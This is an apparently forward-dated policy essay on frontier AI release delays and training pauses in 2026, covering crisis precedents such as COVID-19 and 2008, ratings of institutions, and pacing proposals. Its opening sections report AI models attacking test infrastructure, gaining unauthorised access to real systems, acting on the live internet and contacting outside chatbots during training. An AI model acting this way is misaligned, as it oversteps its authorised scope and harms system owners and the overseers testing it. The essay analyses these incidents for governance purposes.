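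Astra came out 27 days later, but OpenAI had not announced a release date, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that time was a delay. OpenAI released the model after it did well in a test based on the Hugging Face breach. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

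Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares Astra's phased launch with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but it already had experience with phased releases, having restricted GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

### Anthropic's halt to outside tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Five days later, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in response, the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

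Reuters reported on 31 August that outside testing had resumed, although Gizmodo read the same announcement as leaving the end date open. Most of the training had restarted by then, but OODA Loop notes that some high-risk parts were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. One drawback of the halt was that outsiders could not run cyber tests on Anthropic's unreleased models for several weeks.

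Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have paused separately, in response to similar incidents. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, but Anthropic probably paused before OpenAI disclosed its own. If "several weeks" means at least three, Anthropic had paused by about 10 August, and OpenAI did not disclose its two-week pause until 18 August.

UK AISI supplied evidence about one incident, but Anthropic already knew about the other three. Part of the response also began earlier, in early April, when Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Gizmodo. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour,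 so its ordinary checks would not have prompted the halt.

### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both may have contributed, since stopping the one run would have dealt with the September incident. The pause ended on 1 October.

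The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its authorised scope far more reliably than its predecessor, but GPT-6.1 fell short in this respect. The company therefore applied roughly the same standard to both models, and that standard seems to have affected its decisions. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so users waited perhaps a month longer for an improved model.

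Much less is known about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it in mid-September while implying that AI companies did not need to slow down together. He used the delay as an example of a company acting responsibly on its own. Without the original release date or the test results, outsiders cannot check whether safety was the main reason.

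### Releases that went ahead

Anthropic and Google do not appear to have waited for OpenAI during its second pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, a day before the pause ended, though it restricted access at first.

These releases suggest that outside pressure alone did not cause OpenAI's pause. All three companies faced the same White House, similar legal uncertainty and growing public concern about AI, yet Anthropic and Google did not pause. OpenAI differed because it had just had another incident and one of its models had failed an internal test. The comparison would be stronger if the public knew how Opus 5.5 and Argon had done in similar tests.

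Opus 5.5 also shows why a training pause may not affect a company's next release. Anthropic had stopped some training only weeks earlier, but a developer can still launch a model it has already trained. The effect of the pause may appear months later, when it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary delay.

No public document shows a developer making its decision depend on a rival's in any of the nine cases, so none counts as coordination. OpenAI's public 11-day pause in September was a small test of how its competitors would respond. Anthropic still released a model, ten days after its own chief executive had called for slower development. But OpenAI had not offered to keep waiting if the others joined it, so the episode does not show how they would have responded to such an offer.

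### Which explanations fit?

Government pressure explains the two June cases. Internal rules explain the Astra delay better than they explain any other case, and they probably also explain the shelving of GPT-6.1. They explain OpenAI's first pause less well, because the company said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its existing framework. In February, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, so that pledge no longer bound it when it stopped some training in the summer.

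Fear of regulation may have contributed to the August decisions, since the Fable order had shown that the government could take a model offline. However, officials were still working out their review process in early August, and Axios reported that companies briefed on it did not yet know how long a review would take or who would examine the models. At the briefing on OpenAI's pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate "across labs and across countries", which suggests that the company was not only trying to keep governments away.

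Legal exposure is harder to rule out. A company whose agents have broken into other organisations' computers has a strong legal reason to stop and fix the problem, whether or not it worries about safety. California did not sue OpenAI until 16 November, so the suit cannot have caused the earlier pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have expected one. Neither company cited legal risk in its announcement, and few companies would. Internal emails could show whether it played a part, if the state or the Federal Trade Commission obtains them.

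Both companies also had stock market listings to consider. Financial Express' *Trump admin asks OpenAI to ‘stagger’ GPT 5.6 release* reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing in June at a target valuation of up to $1 trillion, and was considering waiting until 2027. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that White House hostility could have obstructed Anthropic's listing. This risk may have encouraged Anthropic to settle, but the company had still refused to withdraw Fable on 12 June.

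It is unclear whether Anthropic's listing affected the timing of its last postponement. The postponement came about ten days after the shares began trading, so the company was not simply trying to look careful before the sale. But it may have waited because announcing a six-week delay before the listing could have lowered the share price. METR's review and Anthropic's own warning to investors about faster AI research had also appeared earlier that month, and they could explain the timing without the listing.

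The GPT-5.6 case best supports commercial timing as an explanation. According to The Information, Altman told staff that accepting the government's request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. Commercial timing explains Astra less well, because OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic and said that its security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A company could attract publicity by restricting a launch and calling the model too dangerous to release in full, without also stopping its training. OpenAI may have lost little by shelving GPT-6.1 if it already knew that GPT-6.2 was nearly ready.

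### What the public record leaves out

The companies produced most of the evidence about their own decisions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left some matters undisclosed even after publishing a technical account of the breach. The Fable case has more independent sources, but many were anonymous and had an interest in defending either Anthropic or the government.

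Delays that companies kept quiet are missing. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified that it held up models, but nobody outside the company knows which ones. Meta's delay might also have stayed private if Zuckerberg had not used it in an argument.

These gaps can make public incidents look more important than they are. Suppose developers delay 40 models in a year, 5 of them after a public incident. They announce all 5 of those but only 4 of the other 35. Incidents would then account for 5 of the 9 delays outsiders can see, but only 5 of the 40 that happened. Boards, safety teams and evaluators who raise concerns early would get too little credit, because a problem they catch before anyone is harmed may never become public.

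## Do past crises show which institutions can be relied on?

Most institutions that oversee AI are only a few years old, and none has had to handle a major AI disaster. People predicting how governments would cope therefore argue from older crises, especially the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis. Their conclusions depend heavily on which crisis they choose and which part of it they look at.

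### The debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo

In the 2021 debate that produced the ten-year guess about replacing ASML, Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether governments would prepare for dangerous AI. Ngo has worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI.

Yudkowsky saw the coordination of the Cold War as the most anyone could hope for. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided steps that might lead to full nuclear war and installed a direct line between their leaders. He doubted that today's governments could set up the hotline if it didn't already exist.

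He thought governments would most likely do nothing in advance, just as they had not prepared for the mortgage crisis of 2007 before borrowers began to default. He put the chance above 50% that a given government, such as the American or British one, would prepare for AI no better than governments had prepared for that crisis or for pandemics before 2020. If governments did react, he expected them to do the wrong thing in some way nobody could predict. His example was the US drug regulator, the FDA, which he said had banned hospitals from using their own COVID tests while the official tests were giving bad results.

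Ngo suggested another possible lesson from the pandemic, that governments are "very willing to restrict the use of novel technologies" even when this is extremely expensive and the risk is small. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He said the hospitals' tests were well established, and governments that followed Ngo's rule would have agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses and other organisms new abilities and can make them more dangerous. Ngo replied that he was not predicting such behaviour, only pointing out that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic interpretation. He then asked how anyone could have forecast the severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not realised lockdowns were an option.

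This admission weakens Yudkowsky's argument. His rule that governments will either do nothing or make an unpredictable mistake fits almost any failure, and it failed to predict the largest government intervention of the pandemic. But lockdowns don't fit Ngo's rule well either, because they restricted schools, shops and travel rather than a new technology. They show that governments will accept enormous disruption once people are dying, but not that they will act beforehand.

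Yudkowsky also guessed that two governments might hold a discussion between cabinet officials. Governments have already done more than that, and before a major disaster. Several have founded testing institutes, the EU has passed the AI Act, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June 2026. However, governments also had pandemic plans and stockpiles before 2020, and many of those proved inadequate.

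### How much "competent power" would it take?

After the debate, Ngo tried to make the disagreement more precise. In the write-up he and Yudkowsky published, he asked how seriously decision-makers would have to take AI risk before adopting a given measure against it, and how powerful and competent they would have to be for the measure to work. He combined the answers into one quantity, the "amount of competent power applied", and used it to rank past efforts roughly from least to most.

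1. Banning chemical and biological weapons
2. The response to COVID-19
3. Nuclear non-proliferation
4. The International Space Station, which cost the United States about $75 billion
5. Action on climate change, with more than $154 billion of American spending
6. The Apollo programme, which cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars
7. The First World War
8. The Second World War

He then guessed where three possible measures would fall on this scale.

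| Measure | Ngo's comparison | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI | Banning chemical and biological weapons | Closer to the First World War |
| The US and China enforce a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy | Action on climate change | No direct reply |
| The US and China build advanced AI together in good faith | The Apollo programme | Strange to rank it hardest, since two governments could decide it alone |

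Yudkowsky thought coordination gets harder the more countries it involves, the more completely they must comply, and the more their leaders and citizens dislike the measure. He expected that only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would gain significant time.

Ngo thought governments and society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as into COVID-19. He considered an effort as large as the one on climate change plausible but unlikely. On his own scale, the likely effort would be enough for the first measure but not for the other two. He expected the case for action to grow stronger as AI systems misbehaved in more convincing ways. Even so, he conceded that the measures required too much competent power to justify the optimism about AI governance he had brought to the debate.

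The scale is useful because it makes people state what a proposal would require of governments, but a single ranking doesn't show why an effort might fail. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a government takes a risk seriously enough and a 30% chance that it then acts competently, so the measure has a 24% chance of working. Convincing every official would raise this only to 30%, while doubling the chance of competent action would raise it to 48%. In that case, training inspectors would achieve more than another public warning.

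The scale also doesn't measure whose interests competent people serve. Ngo, who now works independently, has since argued that the most important lesson of the last decade is how AI companies captured "AI safety" and what could have prevented it. A government might take the risk seriously and hire capable experts but still get poor advice if those experts depend on the companies.

### Did governments fail across the board?

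Governments responded very differently to the same virus. By mid-2022, the official death toll was about 3,000 per million people in the United States and about 360 per million in Australia. Australia's closed borders and lockdowns also did a lot of harm, and some critics think they lasted far too long. But the early responses of Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan show that a bad start was avoidable. Taiwan, which had suffered from the related disease SARS in 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019.

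The performance of American agencies also varied. The Federal Reserve acted within weeks in March 2020, partly by reviving lending programmes it had created in 2008. The FDA's rules on laboratories' own tests held up testing for several weeks before it relaxed them at the end of February 2020, but it authorised the first vaccine that December, only eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A general judgement of the government's competence therefore predicts little. It is more useful to ask whether an agency has the money, legal powers and practice to do a specific job.

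Practice helps most when the next problem resembles the last one. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* considers what would happen if AI advanced gradually enough for institutions to learn from weaker systems. It points out that countries had learned from SARS, but some of those lessons were less useful against COVID-19 because people without symptoms could spread it. Most Western governments did not use the warning they had from China, which gave them at least a month, to build up supplies and testing. A later update found that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant, though Canada and the UK imposed travel bans when it was already spreading at home. By analogy, the escapes of AI agents from tests in 2026 may have prepared companies for another escape, but not for a model that behaves well until it is widely deployed.

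Whether an institution responds in time also depends on how fast the danger grows. Many institutions took about two months to respond to COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. Cases that double every four days grow more than 30,000-fold in 60 days. A two-month response could be fast enough for an AI risk that builds up over years, but it would be too slow to stop a model released within days of its announcement, as GPT-6 Astra was.

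Differences between countries are also less reassuring if one country's failure can harm all the others. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 70% chance of responding well to a danger. If each response protects only that country's people, seven countries will be safe on average. If a single bad response is enough to cause a worldwide disaster, all ten must respond well, and the chance of that is about 3%. The odds are better for AI because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China. If only those two governments need to respond well, the chance is 49%.

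### Gain-of-function research as a trial run

Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 debate, thought the pandemic had already been a fair test of whether the world would coordinate on AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), he recalled advising people in early 2021 to improve governments' handling of biological risks as practice for AI. He argued that if the world could not ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, it would not coordinate on AI. This research should be much easier to stop than AI development, since few people profit from it and governments often fund it, but Soares saw almost no progress.

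Readers answered with cases in which governments had acted sensibly, or at least forcefully. These included fixing the Y2K computer bug, the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons. One reader also wrote that campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so a verdict in 2022 would be premature. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has.

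The United States did later restrict the research, but slowly. A 2011 American policy covered only influenza, and its scope widened after a series of laboratory safety scares in 2014 (Evans and Muldoon, 2021). The government then paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and lifted the pause in 2017. It published a broader framework in May 2024, but according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, officials were only starting to apply it when Donald Trump was elected. In May 2025 Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and an end to that funding in countries such as China.

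In *Caring, the problem within*, Wain-Hobson, a critic of the research, counts 13 years of effort before this US restriction and notes that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. Soares was therefore too pessimistic about the United States but has been right so far about worldwide coordination. The pandemic probably contributed to the restriction, because many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, but the restriction came only after a change of government.

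It also relied mainly on withholding government grants. That can stop much of virology, but it works poorly on frontier AI because developers raise their money from investors and customers.

### Which features carry over to AI?

The table compares these precedents with a joint delay of frontier AI. Its entries are simplified, and "profit" means the money companies stood to lose by accepting limits.

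| Case | Main actors | Profit at stake | Could others check? | Institutions beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Two states | None | Yes, by testing the line | Disarmament talks | Working line |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Most states | Little | No inspections | Disarmament talks | Secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Most states | Little | Yes, with inspectors | A 1925 ban on use | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some later use |
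| Gain-of-function limits | Laboratories and their funders | Little | Partly | Research agencies | American limits, no global ban |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | States with reactors | Some | Partly | International Atomic Energy Agency | Binding conventions |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Large banks and their regulators | Very high | Mostly, from banks' reports | Central banks, G20 | Stricter rules for banks |
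| WannaCry, 2017 | Hackers and software users | Little | Poorly | National cyber agencies | Mainly national reforms |
| COVID-19 | Nearly all states | High | Partly | World Health Organization | Mostly separate national responses |
| Joint delay of frontier AI | A few developers, mainly in two states | Very high | Partly | New testing bodies | None so far |

The hotline is a good precedent for the AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing. It needed only two governments, cost little and did not stop either side from building weapons. A joint delay would require much more of both countries, and another Cold War precedent falls between the two. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) recounts that the Baruch Plan, an early attempt to put nuclear technology under international control, failed, but that test bans and non-proliferation rules followed. Shared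 safety technologies also made accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons less likely. AI developers could similarly share ways to contain their models while still competing.

The weapons bans show why profit and verification matter. Carl Shulman argued in the comments on the write-up that chemical weapons were easier to give up because they had little military value. He added that the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after agreeing to ban such weapons, and that the United States could not be sure it was doing so. AI developers would have to give up far more money than weapons makers did. Outsiders could probably detect a huge new data centre, but would find it much harder to tell what its chips were computing or whether a company was using a finished model internally.

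AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that it could produce more and more wealth up to some unknown point at which it destroys the world, as Yudkowsky argues in a passage quoted in the discussion of Soares's post. Developers may earn more from each more capable model without knowing which one will be too dangerous, so an agreement would have to set a limit while experts still disagreed about where the danger began.

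The 2008 financial crisis is the best precedent for regulating a very profitable industry. But governments had unusual power over banks then because many banks needed rescuing. An AI developer that causes a serious incident might still have plenty of cash and customers, and governments would then have to rely on legal powers they already had.

### Do crises create institutions or speed them up?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that a crisis may be the only realistic route to strong international rules for AI. Their study for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, appeared in March, before the Hugging Face breach. They think the United States has little reason to constrain its industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. A crisis could change both countries'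 positions briefly, until attention moves elsewhere.

Past crises mainly show that emergencies speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. Officials in an emergency have little time to draft a treaty or recruit inspectors, so they use whatever laws, forums and experts they already have. Chatham House identifies four factors that help a crisis lead to lasting change.

- People see the event as a shared danger and not an isolated failure.
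- Someone has the recognised authority to decide quickly.
- Institutions exist that can put the decision into practice.
- The main parties have enough reason to maintain the reform afterwards.

After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency gave governments a place to negotiate binding conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had staff, data and emergency powers. The Financial Stability Board, which countries created afterwards to monitor the financial system, replaced an existing forum. Under a reform from that period, regulators score the world's largest banks, and a bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. A similar rule for AI could require stricter safeguards when a model reaches a set test score, so that officials would not have to argue for them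 again with every model.

WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web address, and the UK's new National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response. Britain then reformed how it handles such attacks, but little changed internationally, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction.

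The events of 2026 fit this pattern so far, because the Commerce Department and California both used existing law when they acted against AI companies.

COVID-19 fits the theory less well. The World Health Organization (WHO) had existed since 1948, and binding rules already required 196 countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments mostly acted on their own. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the WHO was already weak and could not enforce anything, while countries argued over the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. This explanation is plausible, but the atomic energy agency could not force countries to make their reactors safe either. No case could contradict the theory if an institution counts as a real mechanism only when it succeeds.

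Chatham House concludes that the response to the 2008 crisis benefited from shared harm, existing institutions, a clear cause and concentrated authority, and that the response to COVID-19 met none of these conditions adequately. Because all four conditions differed between the two crises, the study cannot show which mattered most.

A better explanation for the difference between Chernobyl and COVID-19 may be how much governments had to give up to cooperate. They gave up little under the nuclear conventions of 1986, which required states to warn one another about accidents and provided for mutual help. During the pandemic, cooperation could mean sending scarce vaccines abroad while their own voters were still waiting. A weak institution may be enough to secure the first kind of cooperation but not the second.

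Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for an AI crisis with draft treaties, private diplomatic channels and testing institutes that have a formal role in emergencies. The channels would probably help with warnings even without enforcement powers. A joint delay would be much more like sharing vaccines, because each government would have to hold back its own companies while worrying that the other was not doing the same.

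## Which institutions are realistic levers for coordination?

An institution can have great influence over one developer and still be unable to coordinate several. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt an OpenAI model, but Anthropic and Google can still release theirs and would face one fewer competitor. To coordinate developers, an institution has to bind several of them at once or let each make its decision depend on what the others do. The influence formula can measure this if the outcome is defined as a joint delay instead of a single company's delay, and by that measure the committee has almost no influence.

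### Six tests

The tables below rate ten kinds of institution as strong, partial or weak on six tests.

1. **Authority:** Can it stop or delay a model at some decision point?
2. **Information:** Can it find out what developers are doing?
3. **Speed:** Can it act within weeks?
4. **Incentive:** Does it have reasons to act?
5. **Coverage:** How many frontier developers can it reach?
6. **Resistance to reversal:** Would its decision survive a new leader, a lawsuit or commercial pressure?

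Ratings marked "J" are mainly judgements. The others rest on laws, contracts or events covered in earlier sections, although the line between "partial" and "strong" is always a judgement too.

| Institution | Authority | Information | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company boards | Strong: can overrule the chief executive | Strong (J): can question any employee | Strong (J): can meet within days |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Partial: can refuse new supply | Weak (J): see usage, not capabilities | Partial: cloud in days, chips in months |
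| US executive branch | Partial: export law, but no licensing power | Partial: tests models by agreement | Strong: acted on Fable within a day |
| US Congress | Strong: could create a power to block training | Partial: subpoenas, few technical staff | Weak: has passed no frontier law |
| US states | Partial: can fine and sue | Partial: receive incident reports | Weak (J): enforcement takes months or years |
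| European AI Office | Strong: can order a model withdrawn from the EU | Strong: can demand documents and access | Weak (J): similar cases took years |
| Chinese government | Strong: can refuse registration | Strong (J): can demand what it wants | Strong: stopped Ant's listing in days |
| Courts | Strong: can issue injunctions | Strong: can compel testimony | Weak: most cases outlast a release |
| Independent evaluators | Weak: cannot order anything | Partial: see what developers allow | Partial: need weeks or months |
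| US–China dialogue | Weak: has no binding powers | Weak: no shared test results | Weak: meets rarely |

| Institution | Incentive | Coverage | Resistance to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company boards | Partial (J): mission competes with revenue | Weak: one company each | Weak: can rewrite most safety rules |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Weak: earn money by selling | Strong: nearly every developer needs TSMC | Weak (J): can resume sales at any time |
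| US executive branch | Partial: fears attacks, but also losing to China | Partial: mainly American developers | Weak: a president can revoke orders |
| US Congress | Partial (J): voters worry, companies lobby | Partial (J): American developers and foreign ones selling there | Strong: repeal needs a new law |
| US states | Strong: have passed laws and sued | Partial: large developers doing business there | Partial: federal law could override them |
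| European AI Office | Partial (J): legal duty, but American pressure | Strong: everyone selling general-purpose models in the EU | Partial: lawmakers have postponed other duties |
| Chinese government | Partial (J): wants control, but also to catch up | Partial: mainly Chinese developers | Weak (J): leaders can change course alone |
| Courts | Weak: must wait for a lawsuit | Weak: only the parties | Partial: appeals can overturn orders |
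| Independent evaluators | Strong (J): exist to find problems | Partial: METR has examined four companies' models | Weak: developers can end access |
| US–China dialogue | Partial (J): both fear accidents and falling behind | Strong: covers nearly all frontier developers | Weak: either side can leave |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because strength on one test often cannot make up for weakness on another. A court that can obtain every document in a company is little help if it rules a year after a model's release. But institutions can make up for each other's weaknesses. Congress could give an agency lasting authority over American developers, the agency could act quickly, and evaluators could tell it what was happening inside the companies.

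For the next few months, the US executive branch is the best existing lever for coordinating American developers. If the president opposed coordination, Congress would also be a weaker lever, because he can veto its bills. China's government could probably restrain its developers more easily than any American institution could restrain American ones, but persuading it to do so would be difficult.

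The tables omit insurers, standards bodies and the UN's scientific panel because none of them can directly stop a training run. They can help others do so, for example by supplying a definition or evidence.

### A three-month delay, step by step

Suppose Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are to delay their largest new training runs from March to May 2027.

The chief executives of AI developers could propose a slowdown. In September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, has implied that no slowdown is needed. A developer also gains most from a delay that starts just after it has finished a large training run. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei suggested slowing it. Rivals might trust a proposal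 from the White House more, but Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown.

CAISI is the best candidate to define which training runs are covered, because it knows how to test models and does not compete with their developers. A limit on computing power is easy to write down, but a developer could evade it by splitting a run into smaller ones. A capability limit is closer to the real concern, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. CAISI could combine the two by applying a computing limit only to developers whose best current model has reached a score considered dangerous.

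The definition also has to cover both main stages of training, because developers could otherwise move their chips to the stage it left out. Anthropic's current postponement applies to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, while its smaller-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI's first pause applied to reinforcement learning, which comes later.

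Embedded evaluators could verify compliance if all five companies let them see what each large group of chips is doing. METR already has people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other three companies would need similar arrangements before March. Cloud companies and utilities can provide a rough check, because a large training run uses a lot of power, but they may not be able to tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

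At present, nobody could adequately punish a company that breaks the delay. A developer could write the delay into its safety framework, and breaking it might then violate California's SB 53. But if a secret three-month lead is worth $5 billion and evaluators would catch half of all cheating, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to deter cheating, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The other developers could respond by resuming their own training, but that would end the delay.

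Congress could most reliably make coordination between AI companies lawful. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that companies obeying a binding law are not conspiring against their customers. Without a law, even the Justice Department's approval would not stop state attorneys general or customers from suing. Holland & Knight consider existing protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partial.

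The Treasury leads the talks with Beijing, and the Commerce Department controls chip exports. A three-month American delay does not legally need China's consent, but someone has to convince the president and the five companies that Chinese developers will not overtake them during it.

### How the steps multiply

A joint delay fails if any necessary step fails, so it can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. In an invented example with three steps, there is an 80% chance that all five developers agree, a 70% chance that evaluators can then verify the delay, and a 50% chance that the companies' lawyers then approve it. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, or 28%. With six steps at 80% each, it would be about 26%.

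Improving the weakest step usually helps most. Raising the developers' chance of agreeing from 80% to 90% lifts the overall chance from 28% to 31.5%, while raising the legal step from 50% to 60% lifts it to 33.6%. A step can also be replaced, but the substitute may weaken something else.

| Approach | All five take part | Evaluators can verify it | It is lawful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between companies | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
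| Separate decisions, based on published evaluations | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Agreement, with a 60% chance of a second legal route if the first fails | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

The second approach is legally safer but gives each company less assurance that the others will wait. If the chance that all five took part fell below about 44%, the approach would be worse than an ordinary agreement.

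A law would replace both the agreement and the legal approval. Those two steps have a combined chance of 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so a law would improve on 0.28 only if Congress had more than a 40% chance of passing it in time. That seems unlikely by March but much more plausible over several years. A law could also include a large penalty, which these figures leave out.

Each probability in the calculation is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. One event can change all of these probabilities. For example, if the president backed the delay, developers would be more willing to join, evaluators would get better access, and lawyers would worry less.

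### What survives if China does not take part?

Without China, American institutions could still take all the domestic steps: defining the runs, inspecting the companies, punishing cheating and making the delay lawful. China's absence would mainly affect whether American developers and officials wanted to start, and how long they could continue.

If American developers made no progress during a three-month delay and Chinese developers kept their pace, the average American lead that Epoch AI measured would shrink from seven months to four, and the smallest from four months to one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. One three-month delay therefore seems likely to leave the Americans ahead, but three in a row probably would not.

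These figures may exaggerate the loss. During a delay, American developers could keep improving their safeguards and existing models, and Chinese developers may progress more slowly with fewer new American models to learn from. But an American delay would not keep a dangerous capability from the public for long if a Chinese company reached it and published the weights.

Neither an indefinite pause nor a permanent limit on what AI systems can do would last without China's participation. Chip controls could provide more time, and Amodei wants to combine them with slower development. But this makes a later agreement harder, because China would have to accept limits from a position of weakness. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global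 AI governance. China would have more reason to join a delay that applied equally to it and the United States, but the United States would then have to give up some of its advantage.

### Proposals for pacing

Most people who call for pacing want AI to advance more slowly than it otherwise would, without stopping. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter, told its critics that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still allow faster progress than today's (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

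In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps to pace AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was embedded evaluators, whom he compared to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to start voluntarily because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

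By 30 November, Amodei was relying much more on Congress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes binding rules for frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two rules that would directly affect the pace of development.

- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
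- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no figures.

The waiting period could have a large effect if developers depend heavily on their newest models. If each generation takes 120 days to build and developers need the newest model from the first day, a 90-day wait would extend the cycle to 210 days and cut the number of generations from about three a year to fewer than two. If older models are nearly as useful for research, the effect would be much smaller. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as safety work, since research that makes a model more reliable can make it more capable too.

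A few hours after Amodei published his proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each shared threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article. Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce the limits, but in June OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

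Another design, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett and described by Felstead, ties pauses to test results. A developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend in court than a direct agreement between rivals, but still risky, because one company's failed test restricts another company's work.

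Some researchers want much stricter limits. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development anywhere. They want countries to eventually use it to halt such development, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that it is safe to continue.

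| Proposal | Main institutions | Most doubtful step (a judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Companies, evaluators, democratic governments | Rivals keeping a voluntary agreement |
| Amodei, November | Congress, a federal agency, evaluators | Passing the law |
| OpenAI, November | Developers sharing thresholds | Enforcement |
| Alaga and Schuett | Developers and a common auditor | Making it lawful |
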